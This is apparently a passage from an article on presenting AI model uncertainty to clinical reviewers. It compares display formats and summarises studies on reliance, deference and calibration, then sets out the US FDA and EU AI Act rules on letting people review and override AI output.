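| Percentage | Former smoker (55%) | Looks precise even if nobody has checked its calibration |
| Three grades | Former smoker, low confidence | Hides differences within a grade |
| Words | "I am not sure, but he may be a former smoker" | Reviewer may think the note's author was unsure |
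| Marked passage | The answer with its doubtful words in colour | The model may have hesitated over wording, not facts |
| Source link | Former smoker, linked to "quit? per wife" | Takes time to open and read |

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared several of these forms. The 192 participants each answered eight difficult medical questions using answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. They could search the web and open links to check the answers. One group saw no uncertainty information, a second saw the model's self-reported score for the whole answer, and a third saw a separate score for each step of the reasoning. The fourth group saw words with low token probability on a red background.

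The single score did not make people agree with the model more often, but it made them less confident in their own answers. Scores for each step had the same effect and also reduced checking, as if people were using the scores instead. Marked words made people agree with the model more often. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, though Villavicencio and colleagues note that the questions may have been too hard. Most clinicians could draw on more knowledge of their own, so they might respond differently.

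Lower confidence does not necessarily mean better judgment. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), users of a planning tool were less confident in their decisions when its forecasts included uncertainty, but their confidence was unrelated to how well they performed.

People respond to words that convey a model's doubt. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a language model's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was correct. When the explanations weren't specially worded to convey uncertainty, participants' estimates distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the model's token probabilities, which participants couldn't see. The token probabilities contained useful information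 about the model's errors that its explanations did not convey.

In a second experiment, explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and participants' estimates rose with the confidence expressed. Longer explanations also raised their estimates without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers then kept only the responses whose wording matched the token probability. In this simulation, participants' estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the questions did not become more accurate, because most participants lacked the knowledge to correct the model.

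Villavicencio and colleagues cite earlier work in which the phrase "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. They also cite a study in which ordered levels of uncertainty, similar to three grades, helped people adjust their use of a model. Grades suit a score that takes only a few values, and they avoid suggesting that 0.93 and 0.95 differ meaningfully. A designer still needs labelled cases to set the boundaries between grades and should tell reviewers how often answers in each grade are right.

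Reviewers who get a link to the source instead of a confidence number can check the answer. But a source can also make a wrong answer more convincing, as it did for the dermatology physicians who checked a language model's citations.

Reviewers may also defer to a model in routine use. McLeod, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment*, followed ten auditors who checked therapists' notes against 13 quality criteria. After four months, the auditors began to see Claude Sonnet 4's verdict on each criterion, with a short reason citing the note. Average review time fell from 8.8 to 8.1 minutes. The overall pass rate rose by only about 2%, but individual changes ranged from −35% to +35%, and the large changes were concentrated in criteria where auditors agreed with the model more than 90% of the time. The model may have pointed them to text they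 had been missing, or they may have deferred to it. Nobody independently checked the verdicts, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

Another option is to show the expected loss from acting on an answer. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026) proposes this for detecting an irregular heartbeat, since the same confidence can justify different actions in different patients. It cautions that a figure shown without its assumptions may look more objective than it is, and that the display still needs testing with clinicians.

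More information also takes up more of the screen. Radiologists and AI experts interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) wanted information that suited the task and did not clutter the display. For chart extraction, a sensible design to test would show the supporting sentence beside every answer and a low-confidence mark beside only a few. Reviewers could then check unmarked answers at a glance.

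### What US and EU rules require

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends explaining the software's purpose, inputs, logic and validation in plain language, and telling clinicians about missing or unexpected patient data. These recommendations don't include a confidence score for each output. The sentence from the note would let a clinician review the basis for an answer, but a percentage alone would not.

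The EU's AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices that use AI. Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's expected accuracy and its known risks and, where applicable, help users interpret its output. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. Neither article mentions a confidence score for individual outputs. A provider that displays one would have good reason to state in the instructions how often answers at each confidence level are right, because reviewers need that to interpret the score.
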